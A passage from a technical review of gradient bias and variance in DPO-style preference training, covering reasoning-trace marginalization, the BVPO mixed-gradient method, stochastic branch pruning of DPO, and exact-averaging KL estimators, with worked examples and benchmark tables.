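The answer is now 1.5 times as probable as before, so its true log-ratio is 0.41. Because the reference policy wrote the stored responses, three quarters of the stored copies of this answer come with trace 1, whose log-ratio of −0.41 makes the answer look less probable than before. The average log-ratio over the stored traces is only 0.04. The shortfall of 0.36 equals the KL divergence from the reference policy's posterior over traces to the current policy's. An error in the log-ratio changes the margin and therefore the weight on the pair.

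The direction of the update is also biased. Trace 1 supplies 75% of the gradient for this answer, although the current policy reaches the answer through trace 1 only a third of the time. Phan and colleagues' method has the same problem, and they keep replacing old traces with new ones to limit it.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, however, the bias does not change the final result. If the reward depends only on the answer, the best policy under the trace-based loss multiplies the reference probability of each trace-answer pair by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. This factor is the same for every trace that leads to a given answer, so the answer's marginal probability is multiplied by it too, and the marginal loss has the same solution. The bias matters in real training runs, which are short, use limited data and may involve a policy that can't fit the preferences.

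### How much noise the traces add

Trace noise is the part of the trace-based gradient's variance that would remain if the prompt and both answers were fixed. For a gradient $g_t$, it is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(g_t\mid x,y_w,y_l)]$. It resembles the evaluation noise of a diffusion model but is harder to average out, because a new trace almost never ends in the exact same 300-token answer. The practical way to reduce it is to use more pairs.

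Zhu, Chen and colleagues, who developed BVPO and are a different team from the one behind LLaDA 1.5, measured how much more a model's outputs vary when it thinks. They sampled five responses per question with a trace and five without, from three models that had learned to reason from outputs of DeepSeek-R1:

| | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Qwen-1.5B | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the log-probability, with trace relative to without | 10.2 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
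| Average length, with trace relative to without | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Trace's share of the tokens | 64% | 61% | 55% |

Tokens in the trace were also less predictable than tokens in the answer, with an average negative log-probability 1.15 to 1.73 times as high.

These figures suggest that traces add noise, but they do not measure gradient variance. The five responses to a question differ in their answers as well as their traces, and the spread of their log-probabilities is weak evidence of how much their gradients differ. The earlier rule that the squared norm of a log-probability gradient grows in proportion to length gives a rough estimate. A response that is 64% trace would have about 2.8 times the squared gradient norm of its answer alone, and one that is 55% trace would have about 2.2 times. These increases are substantial, but much less than a factor of 10.

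### Averaging over traces

Averaging the stored answer's probability over several sampled traces and then taking the logarithm gives a biased estimate of the marginal log-probability, because the logarithm is curved. Suppose half of a model's traces give the answer a probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. The marginal probability is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. The estimate is −0.92 on average with one trace and −0.80 with two, so the bias shrinks with more samples but does not disappear.

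*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) accepts this bias and trains on the one-trace version, a lower bound on the log-probability of a known correct answer. The gap between the bound and the log-probability is the KL divergence from the model's distribution of traces to the posterior given that answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) tries to narrow this gap with a second model that proposes traces after seeing a hint about the answer, so that more traces lead to it. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) deals with a related sum in a model that reasons before judging which response is better. It estimates the gradient of the preference probability from sampled traces and divides by an estimate of that probability. The division leaves some bias when there are few samples.

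Phan and colleagues instead sample from the posterior approximately. For each question, their method keeps one trace that led to the correct answer. At every step, it samples a new trace from the current model, which replaces the old one if it also leads to the correct answer. They subtract a control variate, $\kappa\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde c\mid x)$, where $\tilde c$ is the new trace and $\kappa$ is roughly the model's accuracy. This term averages to zero over the model's own traces, for the same reason that a baseline does in REINFORCE, so the average gradient stays the same. If the model is right 90% of the time, a correct new trace contributes a tenth as much as it would without the control variate, while the occasional wrong trace contributes a larger correction. The variance approaches zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

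The method suits mathematics problems, where software can check whether a trace ended in the right number, but it would be hard to use for chat. In general, the method accepts a new trace with probability equal to the stored answer's probability after the new trace divided by its probability after the old one, capped at 1. If the new trace makes each token of a 300-token answer 5% less probable, the method accepts it about once in five million attempts.

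### Mixing in a gradient without traces

BVPO avoids the sum by using a second set of preference pairs. To create them, the software inserts an empty thinking block after the prompt, so the model answers at once. With no trace to sample, the DPO gradient on such a pair, $g_e$, has no trace noise. BVPO takes a weighted average of the two gradients:

$$g_c = \alpha\, g_t + (1-\alpha)\, g_e, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

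The first theorem concerns trace noise. Only $g_t$ depends on the sampled traces, so

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{traces}}(g_c) = \alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{traces}}(g_t).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the trace noise falls to a quarter, but multiplying $g_t$ by 0.5 and adding nothing would reduce it just as much. This scaling would only halve the step size and leave the noise just as large relative to the signal. With AdamW, which rescales each entry of the gradient, the scaling would have almost no effect.

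The second theorem is more informative because it includes bias. It gives the weight that minimizes the mean squared error relative to the gradient of the marginal loss:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\|b_e\|^2 - b_t^\top b_e + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_e - \Sigma_{te})}{\mathbb{E}\,\|g_t - g_e\|^2}.$$

Here $b_t$ and $b_e$ are the biases of the two gradients, $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance matrix of $g_e$, and $\Sigma_{te}$ holds the covariances between $g_t$ and $g_e$. If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, the best weight is 0 or 1, respectively. The mixture with the best weight never has a higher mean squared error than either gradient alone.

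Suppose the trace-based gradient is unbiased with a variance of 9, and the empty-trace gradient has no variance and a squared bias of 1. The best weight on the trace-based gradient is then 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. This gives a mean squared error of 0.01 × 9 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.9, compared with 9 for the trace-based gradient alone and 1 for the empty-trace gradient alone. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from switching to the empty-trace gradient.

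However, as with the capped gradients in the first section, a lower mean squared error does not guarantee a better update. The next table shows three one-parameter cases that fit the example's description, each with a best weight of 0.1 and a mean squared error of 0.9. The last two columns assume normally distributed noise.

| True gradient | Empty-trace gradient | Mixture's average | Wrong sign, trace-based gradient | Wrong sign, mixture |
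|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 25% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 37% | 37% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 43% | 91% |

In the first case, the empty-trace gradient points in the right direction and mixing helps greatly. In the second case, it is zero and mixing only makes the steps smaller. In the third case, it points in the wrong direction, and the mixture with the lowest mean squared error usually moves the parameter in the wrong direction too.

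Which case applies depends on how much the model's two modes have in common. The empty-trace pairs train the model to answer without thinking, so they can improve its answers after thinking only through parameters that both modes use. If the modes used separate parameters, every parameter involved in thinking would be in the second case. In a real model they share all their parameters, and a better style of answer probably helps both modes, so the first case seems plausible for chat, though the theorem doesn't establish this.

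### Choosing the weight

The formula for the best weight needs the biases, which are differences from the marginal gradient, and nobody can compute that gradient. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, studied this problem in medical statistics, where a small randomized trial gives a noisy but unbiased estimate and a large observational study gives a precise but possibly biased one. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives an estimate of the bias, but if the two are independent, this difference is at least as noisy as the unbiased estimate. In the example above, that would mean detecting a bias of 1 from a difference with a standard deviation of 3.

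For a single number with normally distributed noise, no way of combining the estimates is more accurate than the unbiased one at every level of bias. Oberst and colleagues note that with three or more numbers, some estimators always have a lower total squared error, though not a lower error for each number. A gradient has billions of entries, so an adaptive weight with this guarantee might be possible. But the guarantee would require an unbiased trace-based gradient, and it would apply to squared error, not to the direction of the update.

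The BVPO team set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for every model in its experiments and reported no results for other weights. In the worked example, a weight of 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 2.5, which is much lower than the error of the trace-based gradient but higher than that of the empty-trace gradient alone. When one gradient has only variance and the other only bias, equal weights give a lower error than either gradient alone if the variance and the squared bias are within a factor of three of each other. Nobody has measured whether they are that close, so the experiments test a simple average rather than the theory's optimal mixture.

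### Bias, variance and the error floor

BVPO's third theorem adapts a standard analysis of gradient descent with biased gradients. It assumes that the gradient of the marginal loss never changes faster than $L$ times the distance the parameters move, and that the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/L$. If the squared bias is at most $B^2$ and the variance at most $\sigma^2$, then over $K$ steps

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{marg}}(\theta_k)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{marg}}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)}{K\eta} + \underbrace{B^2 + \eta L\,\sigma^2}_{\text{error floor}},$$

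where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the error floor remains. The variance is multiplied by $\eta L$, so smaller steps reduce its effect, while the bias enters at full strength. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, obtain a similar floor and show that the bias term is unavoidable in general.

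The BVPO team proves that the weight with the lowest mean squared error also gives the lowest floor when $\eta L = 1$. This is the largest step size the theorem allows. With smaller steps, variance matters less and the best weight moves toward the trace-based gradient. For the gradients in the worked example, the floor is:

| Weight on the trace-based gradient | Floor when ηL = 1 | Floor when ηL = 0.01 |
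|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.92 | 7.62 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 0.09 |

When $\eta L$ is 0.01, the best weight is 0.92 instead of 0.1, and using only the trace-based gradient is almost as good. The first term of the bound is inversely proportional to $\eta$, so smaller steps also slow training, and a short run may still favor the less noisy gradient. The team describes $\eta L = 1$ as a standard choice but did not measure $L$ for its models. It also trained them with AdamW, which the theorem doesn't cover.

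Ajalloeian and Stich show that gradient descent can still reach a point where the true gradient is zero if the bias is always smaller than the true gradient by a fixed factor, because the bias also vanishes there. Only the part of the bias that doesn't vanish with the true gradient limits how small that gradient can get. With a flexible policy, the trace-based loss and the marginal loss share a solution where the average trace-based gradient is zero, so its bias may do less lasting harm than a bound with a constant $B$ suggests.

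### Results on three distilled models

The BVPO experiments used the three models from the noise measurements. All three had been trained to reason by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data, without preference training. Each model generated five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM scored only the final answers. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. BVPO also used a second set of pairs, which the same model generated without reasoning traces. Each run lasted one epoch with a batch size of 128.

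The table gives win rates in percent, with GPT-4o as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures include the correction for length.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard, thinking | AlpacaEval 2.0, thinking | Arena-Hard, no thinking | AlpacaEval 2.0, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B, start | 16.3 | 18.4 | 16.7 | 17.0 |
| DPO | 19.1 | 20.4 | 17.7 | 20.7 |
| BVPO | 24.2 | 25.5 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
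| R1-Qwen-1.5B, start | 4.4 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| DPO | 5.1 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| BVPO | 8.7 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, start | 65.4 | 39.6 | 65.2 | 31.8 |
| DPO | 68.7 | 44.3 | 61.6 | 40.0 |
| BVPO | 71.5 | 45.9 | 66.8 | 48.4 |

BVPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons. It led by 4.5 to 6.8 points on every measure for the 7-billion-parameter model. For the other two models with thinking on, it led by only 1.4 to 3.6 points, which is not much more than the sampling error of a single comparison. The improvement with thinking off is expected, since BVPO trained on that mode and DPO did not.

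The team also tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, although the training prompts were general conversation. The average scores were:

| Model | Start | DPO | BVPO | DPO's gain over the start | BVPO's gain over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 60.5 | 61.0 | 62.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 44.7 | 47.8 | 48.7 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

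According to the abstract, BVPO improves reasoning by up to 4.0 points over the base model. That gain is for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where ordinary DPO alone gains 3.1 points. BVPO adds about one point over DPO for each model, but the difference varies by test. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, BVPO scored 2.7 to 3.4 points higher than DPO, but on MATH-500 it scored 0.4 to 1.0 points lower with all three models.

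### Less noise or more data

With $\alpha = 0.5$, BVPO's update is the average of the gradient on trace pairs and the gradient on empty-trace pairs. Ordinary DPO would make the same update on a batch with equal numbers of both kinds of pair. The experiments therefore compare DPO on one dataset with DPO on a larger, more varied one, and the extra data could explain the gain even if trace noise were not reduced.

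There is good evidence that training without thinking can improve a model's answers after thinking. In *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics problems with the thinking block left empty, then tested them with thinking on. The BVPO team used two of the same models. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller model's score rose from 29.6% to 40.1% and the larger one's from 56.3% to 62.0%. Reinforcement learning with thinking on reached only 33.9% and 57.9% with the same amount of computation.

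Xu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to check their work in the visible answer and then also did more checking in their traces. Their result shows that such a transfer can occur in these models and can be larger than BVPO's gains in mathematics. It does not show that the same thing happened in BVPO, because their rewards came from exact checks of mathematical answers rather than preferences.

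The results across models give the variance explanation some support. With thinking on, BVPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard was 5.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 3.6 for the smallest model and 2.8 for the Qwen3 model. Thinking also added the most variance in log-probability for the 7-billion-parameter model and the least for the Qwen3 model. But three models are too few to show a relationship, and on AlpacaEval 2.0 BVPO's lead was larger for the Qwen3 model than for the smallest.

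The BVPO team reports no ablations, but three further runs would help separate the explanations. DPO on two trace pairs per prompt would control for the number of pairs and halve the trace noise without adding the bias of the empty-trace gradient. Training on the empty-trace pairs alone would show whether the trace pairs contribute anything. Training with several values of $\alpha$ would show whether the best weight is larger for models with less trace noise, as the theory predicts when the biases are similar.

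Even if the gain comes only from the extra data, the method may be worth using. Responses without thinking are about a half to a third as long as responses with thinking, so a second set of pairs adds relatively little computation. It also prevents the drop in Arena-Hard score that DPO caused when the Qwen3 model answered without thinking.

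## Accepting more variance to make DPO training cheaper

Most of the methods covered so far spend extra computation, or accept some bias, to get a less noisy gradient. A developer can instead leave out part of the computation at random and accept more noise. *Randomized Automatic Differentiation* (2020) did this for neural networks in general, to save memory. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to DPO and made training about 1.4 times as fast.

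### What a pruned step leaves out

A training step has a forward pass, in which the network computes log-probabilities, and a backward pass, which works back through the same calculations to find the gradient. For each preference pair, DPO needs four forward passes, one for each log-probability, but only two backward passes, because the reference policy is frozen. Wu and colleagues call the computation for one response a branch. They tested three ways to leave something out, which can be used separately or together:

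| Method | Chosen at random | Still computed in full |
|---|---|---|
| Branch pruning | Which of the two responses gets a backward pass | All forward passes |
| Position pruning | 60% of the tokens in each response, whose log-probabilities count | The network's pass over the whole response |
| Sequence pruning | A point between 50% and 100% of the way through each response, where the text is cut off | Everything before the cut |

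Branch pruning still runs every forward pass, so the margin and the weight are exact. To make up for the missing response, the software divides the contribution of the response it keeps by the probability of keeping it, which doubles the contribution when that probability is one half. Position and sequence pruning instead average the log-ratios over the remaining tokens.

### Which loss the estimate is unbiased for

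With branch pruning alone, the expected gradient equals the full gradient of the length-normalized DPO loss, which Wu and colleagues use instead of the original. They checked this on a small Mistral model by averaging the two possible estimates. Their average matched the full gradient to within two parts in ten million.

If position or sequence pruning is also used, the branch estimate is unbiased only for the loss on the remaining tokens, which differs from the loss on full responses. For position pruning the difference is tiny. The average log-ratio is correct in expectation, but noise in the margin raises the expected loss, as it does for diffusion models. If both responses have 200 tokens whose log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, and $\beta = 1$, scoring 60% of the tokens raises the expected loss by at most 0.0002.

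Sequence pruning changes the loss much more, because it always keeps the start of a response and rarely keeps the end. Compared with the full loss, a token in the first half of a response counts about 1.4 times as much in the average log-ratio. A token three quarters of the way through counts 0.6 times as much, and the last few tokens hardly count. If the rejected response is a program with a mistake in its last line, pruning will often remove the mistake before the policy can be trained on it.

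### The variance of choosing one branch

Let $a$ and $b$ be the contributions of the preferred and the rejected response to the gradient of one pair, so that the full gradient is $a + b$. Branch pruning uses $a/q$ with probability $q$ and $b/(1-q)$ with probability $1-q$. The mean is $a + b$, as it should be. The variance is the mean squared length minus the squared length of the mean:

$$\mathrm{Var} = q\,\frac{\|a\|^2}{q^2} + (1-q)\,\frac{\|b\|^2}{(1-q)^2} - \|a+b\|^2 = \frac{\|a\|^2}{q} + \frac{\|b\|^2}{1-q} - \|a+b\|^2.$$

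When $q$ is one half, this becomes

$$2\|a\|^2 + 2\|b\|^2 - \|a+b\|^2 = \|a-b\|^2,$$

the squared length of the difference between the two contributions.

Suppose a model has one parameter, and the preferred response contributes −1.0 to the gradient while the rejected response contributes +0.8, so the full gradient is −0.2. Branch pruning gives either −2.0 or +1.6, which average to −0.2 but have a variance of $(-1.0-0.8)^2 = 3.24$. The standard deviation is nine times the size of the gradient, and half of the estimates have the wrong sign. Reducing the standard deviation to the size of the gradient would require averaging 81 independent draws.

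Changing $q$ hardly lowers the variance. The minimum is 3.20, reached when each branch's probability is proportional to the length of its contribution, which here means choosing the preferred response 56% of the time.

The noise is so large because the two responses' log-probability gradients have a lot in common, and DPO subtracts one from the other. Write the log-probability gradients as $h + u$ for the preferred response and $h - u$ for the rejected one, where $h$ is the shared part. If $\lambda$ is $\beta$ times the weight, the full gradient is

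$$-\lambda(h+u) + \lambda(h-u) = -2\lambda u,$$

and the shared part has disappeared. With only one branch, the estimate is $-2\lambda u - 2\lambda h$ or $-2\lambda u + 2\lambda h$. Its average is still correct, but every single estimate has an error of twice the shared part. In the example, $\lambda h$ is 0.9 and $\lambda u$ is 0.1, so a shared part of 0.9 that would have canceled becomes an error of 1.8.

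How much the gradients of two real responses share depends on the responses' text. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the two responses were single words, "Positive" and "Negative", their gradients pointed in partly opposite directions. When the same words followed in both responses, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement", the gradients pointed in similar directions, and a longer shared ending made them more similar. A large shared part can also make the preferred response less likely during ordinary DPO, which is called likelihood displacement, so pairs that cause it tend to be noisy under branch pruning too.

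### Time and memory

Wu and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of human-labeled pairs, of which they used about 36,000. Each run was a single pass in batches of 64 pairs on eight processors. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network instead of all its parameters. Compared with a standard implementation of DPO, branch pruning had the following effect on training time:

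| Model | Full DPO | Branch pruning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, first run | 188 minutes | 128 minutes | 1.46 |
| Qwen3-4B, second run | 187 minutes | 131 minutes | 1.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 211 minutes | 142 minutes | 1.49 |

The speed-up is about what one would expect if a backward pass takes two to three times as long as a forward pass, including the time to recompute intermediate values discarded to save memory. A full step then takes as long as 8 to 10 forward passes and a pruned step as long as 6 to 7, a speed-up of 1.33 to 1.43. Storing the reference policy's log-probabilities in advance, which the team did not do, would remove two forward passes from each step and raise the estimate to between 1.5 and 1.6. The speed-up cannot reach 2 because the policy still needs a forward pass on both responses.

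Branch pruning saves less memory than time. It cut peak memory by 6% to 7% compared with the standard implementation and by 27% compared with a version of DPO that processes both responses in one batch, but that version uses more memory than the standard one.

Nearly all of the memory that position pruning seems to save can be saved by better programming, without dropping anything from the loss. The output layer produces a score for each token in the vocabulary at every position in the text, and these scores take up a great deal of memory. Computing them only where the response has a token, and not for the prompt or padding, reduced peak memory from 23.6 to 14.7 gigabytes. Randomly dropping 40% of the response's tokens then saved only another 0.6 gigabytes. Position and sequence pruning each shortened training by about 1% or less, which is little benefit for the noise or bias they add.

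### Branch pruning compared with a smaller batch

A developer can also save 30% of the time per step by putting 30% fewer pairs in each batch, which multiplies the variance by 1.43. Branch pruning is worthwhile only if it adds less noise than that. If the two log-probability gradients in a pair are equally long and the average gradient is small compared with the differences between pairs, branch pruning multiplies the variance by $2/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

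| Cosine | Variance relative to full DPO |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1 |
| −0.4 | 1.43 |
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 |

At a speed-up of 1.43, the time saved outweighs the added variance only when the cosine between the gradients is below −0.4. If the gradients are orthogonal, the variance doubles, and the speed-up can't make up for it because it is always less than 2. In that case, batches of 45 pairs with both branches would take about as long as batches of 64 with one branch and give a more precise gradient.

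Branch pruning works best for a one-word answer where the policy gives two options equal probability. According to a theorem by Yuan and colleagues, the cosine is then −1 if the hidden states stay fixed, and doubling either branch gives the exact gradient. With four equally likely options, the cosine rises to −0.33, and branch pruning is no longer worthwhile. Longer responses usually share wording and style, so a smaller batch is probably better for them.

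Developers who use branch pruning anyway could reduce its noise without extra computation. Wu and colleagues choose each pair's branch at random. Choosing exactly 32 preferred and 32 rejected responses for each batch of 64 would keep the estimate unbiased and cancel any shared part that is the same for all pairs.

### Effects on the trained models

Across seven benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, branch pruning lowered average accuracy by 0.25 and 0.45 points in the two Qwen3-4B runs and by 0.31 points for Mistral-7B. DPO itself had improved Qwen3-4B by only about half a point, so the Qwen3-4B losses are large relative to that gain. The table gives percentages for both Qwen3-4B runs.

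| Benchmark | Before DPO | Full DPO | Branch pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven | 57.8 | 58.3 and 58.3 | 58.1 and 57.8 |
| GSM8K | 85.9 | 87.4 and 87.0 | 86.7 and 86.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 52.3 | 53.9 and 53.9 | 53.1 and 53.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 62.8 | 62.5 and 62.5 | 62.0 and 62.0 |

Branch pruning therefore lost half of DPO's average gain in one run and all of it in the other. The model trained with all three kinds of pruning scored 57.7%, slightly below the starting model.

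The optimizer may be part of the reason. AdamW divides each gradient entry by its recent typical size, which includes the noise, so noisier gradients lead to smaller steps in the right direction. If all 64 pairs in a batch had the contributions from the example, −1.0 and +0.8, AdamW would move the parameter only about two thirds as far on average as with full gradients. This would explain the smaller gains on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and a higher learning rate might recover the difference. It does not explain the result on ARC-Challenge, where branch pruning caused a larger drop than full DPO.

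Benchmarks of open-ended writing, which are closer to what preference training is for, showed no clear loss. Another language model judged the responses. Scores on MT-Bench and WildBench rose slightly in all three comparisons, while Arena-Hard scores rose once, fell once and stayed level once. But two full DPO runs that differed only in their random seed scored 50.1% and 44.4% on Arena-Hard, so these tests are too noisy to detect a small difference in quality. The team did not run full DPO on 70% of the pairs, which would have shown whether branch pruning is a better use of the same time.

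### Computing part of an average exactly

Full DPO is the exact average of the two estimates that branch pruning samples from. Replacing a random draw with its exact average is called marginalization, or Rao-Blackwellization. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to reduce the variance of estimates of quantities that depend on a model's own samples, such as the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy.

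The usual way to estimate this divergence is to sample responses from the policy and average their log-ratios. Suppose that at one position in a response, the policy gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 0.5, while the reference policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratio is −0.47 if the policy samples the first token and 0.92 if it samples the second. But the network has already computed the probabilities of both tokens, so the software can use the exact average, 0.22, whichever token is sampled. It does this at every position and adds up the results. Some variance remains because the response is still random.

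The potentials in the title are functions that assign a value to each unfinished response. They split the quantity being estimated into one step per token. The estimate replaces each step with its average over the possible next tokens, and it is unbiased for any reasonable choice of potential. For the KL divergence, the method reduces to one that Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) introduced in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*.

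Amini and colleagues stated that this replacement never increases the variance, but Re and colleagues found a counterexample. In the counterexample, the policy generates "ax" or "bx", each half the time, and the reference policy generates each a quarter of the time. Both responses have a log-ratio of 0.69, so the usual estimate has no variance.

| Response | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Usual estimate | Estimate with exact averages |
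|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| bx | −0.41 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 1.24 |

The two tokens' log-ratios vary in opposite directions and cancel. Exact averaging over the first token replaces its log-ratios of 0.69 and −0.41 with 0.14, which no longer offsets the variation in the second. Branch pruning also removes a cancellation when it drops one of the responses. In practice, exact averaging increased the variance of the KL estimate for only 1.5% of 4,096 prompts. Using the exact average as a control variate with a fitted coefficient reduces the risk of increasing the variance.

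Exact averaging reduces variance most when the two models are similar. In estimates of the KL divergence over 256 tokens, it left 86% of the variance for a GPT-2 model trained with DPO and 77% for the larger Tülu 3, but only 6% to 11% between successive versions of a Gemma 2 model.

Re and colleagues also measured the variance of the KL divergence's gradient at 20 points during the GPT-2 model's DPO training. The estimate with exact averages had 35% of the usual variance at step 50 and 92% at step 938, the end of the run. Early on, it reduced variance as much as taking almost three times as many samples would, but by the end it was equivalent to taking only 9% more. These figures come from one run with one random seed.

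The team took the models from a DPO run but estimated the KL gradients separately, using newly sampled responses, so these gradients do not come from the DPO loss. DPO's loss uses stored responses, so it has no random next token to average over. The technique could help a developer measure how far a DPO policy has moved from its reference policy, but it would not make DPO's updates less noisy.

Exact averaging can help in reinforcement learning, where the KL penalty is part of the objective. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with 18 runs for each way of estimating the penalty's gradient. Exact averaging produced 76% of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL divergence, compared with about half expected if the methods were equally good. In five repeated runs with the same settings, it also gave more consistent rewards and divergences than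 the usual estimate.
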